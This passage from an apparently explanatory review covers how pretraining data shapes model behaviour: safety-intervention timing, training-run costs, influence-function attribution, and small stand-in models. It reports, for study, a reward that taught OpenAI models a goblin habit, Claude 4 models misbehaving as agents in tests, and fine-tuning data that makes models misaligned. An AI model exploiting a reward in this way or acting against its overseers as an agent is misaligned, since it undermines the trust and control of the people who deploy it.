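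Results differ on when in pretraining to intervene. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared interventions that began after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Starting after 20 to 60% often produced the most robust models in ordinary use, but starting immediately was better for a method that steers the model towards safe answers as it writes. Tice and colleagues found a misalignment rate after post-training of 15.2% when documents were added at the very end, and 13.2% when they were added throughout. The interventions and tests differed, which could explain the conflicting results. Different seeds could also explain at least the smaller differences. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes inserting safety reflections at regular intervals in the pretraining text.

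### How developers explain the behaviour of released models

Large developers sometimes publish explanations of a released model's odd behaviour. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI explained why its models had started to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. It traced the behaviour to post-training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward had favoured metaphors with creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

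These figures are strong evidence that the habit came from the personality, and a reward that favoured creatures is a plausible mechanism. They are weaker evidence about how the habit spread to the other personalities, which OpenAI attributes to a feedback loop in training. Repeating the post-training from the same base model without the reward would directly test how the habit spread, and would take far less compute than a new pretraining run.

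Anthropic considered three possible causes for its Claude 4 models' misbehaviour in tests where they acted as agents: its behavioural training had accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, the models had generalised badly from other training, or gaps in the safety training had let them fall back on what they had learned in pretraining. It now thinks the gaps were largely responsible, because nearly all of its safety examples at the time were ordinary chats without tool use. The results of Tice and colleagues fit this account, since their pretraining documents still affected the models' behaviour after post-training that did not cover the tested situations. But their models are much smaller than Claude, and no leading developer appears to have published a test that repeated a released model's pretraining with one part of the corpus changed.

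### The price of enough runs

The obstacle is the cost of pretraining. Even the smallest design in the table above that accounts for run effects takes six pretraining runs, to produce three base models per recipe.

| Model | Reported cost of one run | Six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights (Li and colleagues) | At most 192 H100-hours | 1,152 H100-hours |
| 7 billion weights (Madaan and colleagues) | About 15,000 A100-hours | 90,000 A100-hours |
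| 6.9 billion weights (Tice and colleagues) | About 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 | 120,000 GPU-hours, or $210,000 |
| 32 billion weights (Olmo 3) | $2.75 million | $16.5 million |

The A100 is an older, slower Nvidia chip than the H100. The figure that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports for Madaan and colleagues covers training runs that used less than half as much text as those of Tice and colleagues.

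Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish what a training run costs. At $100 million per run, a round number chosen only for illustration, using six runs to determine the effect of one factor would cost $600 million. The runs would also occupy a large cluster for months, during which the developer could have trained a better model. A company probably wouldn't spend this much to learn the effect of crime novels.

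Branching late in training takes much less compute. The extra billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added at the end are about 0.2% of a run, so a developer could repeat that stage 50 times with a tenth of the compute of a full run. But the results apply to only one pretrained model, and late branches cannot test the effect of text seen early in training.

### Estimating the effect of data without retraining

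Data attribution methods try to calculate what retraining would do. The best known are influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Let $f(W)$ be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability that the assistant grants the short-story request, and let $z$ be one of $N$ training examples. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, removing $z$ moves that minimum slightly, and $f$ changes by about

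$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(W)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, W)$$

Here $\nabla\ell(z,W)$ is the direction in which the weights move to predict $z$ worse. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse amplifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because the weights can move a long way there without raising the loss much. $\nabla f(W)$ converts the movement into a change in behaviour. A crime novel therefore gets a large score if making the network predict it worse would move the weights in a direction that changes how the assistant responds to the request.

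The formula requires training to reach an exact minimum, which large networks never do. $H$ also has one row for each weight in the network, so every practical method uses a rough approximation of it. Finally, the formula describes a small adjustment near the finished weights, whereas a fresh run might end at very different weights.

Other methods follow the actual run step by step. If $z$ was in the batch of $B$ examples at step $k$, and the optimiser used plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, then leaving $z$ out would have changed the final weights by about

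$$\Delta W_T \approx J_{k+1\to T}\;\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla\ell(z, W_k)$$

where $J_{k+1\to T}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the rest of training, $F^{k+1\to T}$, with respect to the weights that it starts from. This approximation works only while small changes stay small. Early in training they often do not, as Kwok and colleagues found, so estimates for early examples deserve less trust than estimates for late ones.

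Sensitivity of this kind is a reason to treat training as random. The effect of $z$ on one particular run is

$$f\big(F(W_0, D, u)\big) - f\big(F(W_0, D\setminus z, u)\big)$$

where $D\setminus z$ is the corpus without $z$. This quantity may be large even if the contents of $z$ hardly matter. Methods that treat training as random estimate the average of the difference over starting weights and noise, or ask how the whole spread of outcomes shifts. Averaging influence scores over several independently trained models is a simple way to approximate this.

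Checking an attribution method requires retraining. A common test trains many small models, each on a random half of the data, and predicts each model's behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples in its half. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour measures how good the scores are. Run effects limit this correlation even for perfect scores. If the choice of half and the seed contribute equally to the variance, the highest possible correlation is about 0.71 with one model per half, and about 0.91 when the test averages the behaviour of five models per half.

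*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses a simpler check on fine-tuning data that makes models misaligned. It removes the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrains and measures the misalignment. As a control, it removes random examples instead, because any smaller dataset might produce less misalignment. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make this practical. Nobody can run the check on pretraining at the scale of a commercial model, so trust in the scores there has to come from smaller experiments.

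Researchers also cannot realistically check the score of a single document this way. If removing one novel changed the refusal rate by 0.01 points, and runs varied as much as in the refusal study, an experiment would need nearly two million runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers can check only the combined effect of many documents. The models of Tice and colleagues could help test attribution methods, because the cause of their differences is known. A method that works should pick out the added documents.

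### Small models as stand-ins

The remaining option is to run the full experiment on small models and assume the result carries over to larger ones. A billion-weight model is small enough that three or even ten runs per recipe are affordable.

Minder and colleagues give the most direct warning that results from a small model may not hold at a larger size. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, early comments improved choices in moral dilemmas by about 2 points over ordinary pretraining. With 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the gain was about 18 points. A developer who screened ideas on the smaller model would have dropped this one. However, each variant had only one run at each size. Using the refusal study's figures, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 2 × 3.44 = 6.9 points, so the 16-point increase only slightly exceeds the resulting threshold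 of 13.5. The results for jailbreaks and for following the written values were similar at both sizes.

Experiments on small models can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recipe for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered pretraining data, with a separate training run for each combination of settings. Unfiltered data gave better results only when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. Researchers who tested only models below that size would have chosen filtering, which was the better choice for small models.

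Some researchers scale down the data as well as the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) builds an artificial world in which every task has two versions, one of which stands for misaligned behaviour, and varies how much of that version the model sees in pretraining. The share made little difference to how widely misalignment later spread for easy tasks, but for a hard task a larger share raised the measure of spread from about 0.20 to 0.37. A setting like this lets researchers vary one factor and hold everything else fixed, which is good for finding out what kinds of effect are possible but not how large they would be in a commercial model.

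A stand-in also has to show the behaviour being studied. A model with a billion weights may be unable to write a convincing scam email, and may not distinguish a request for a real one from a request for one in a story. In that case, training ten such models with crime novels and ten without would not help us find where our assistant learned to make that distinction.
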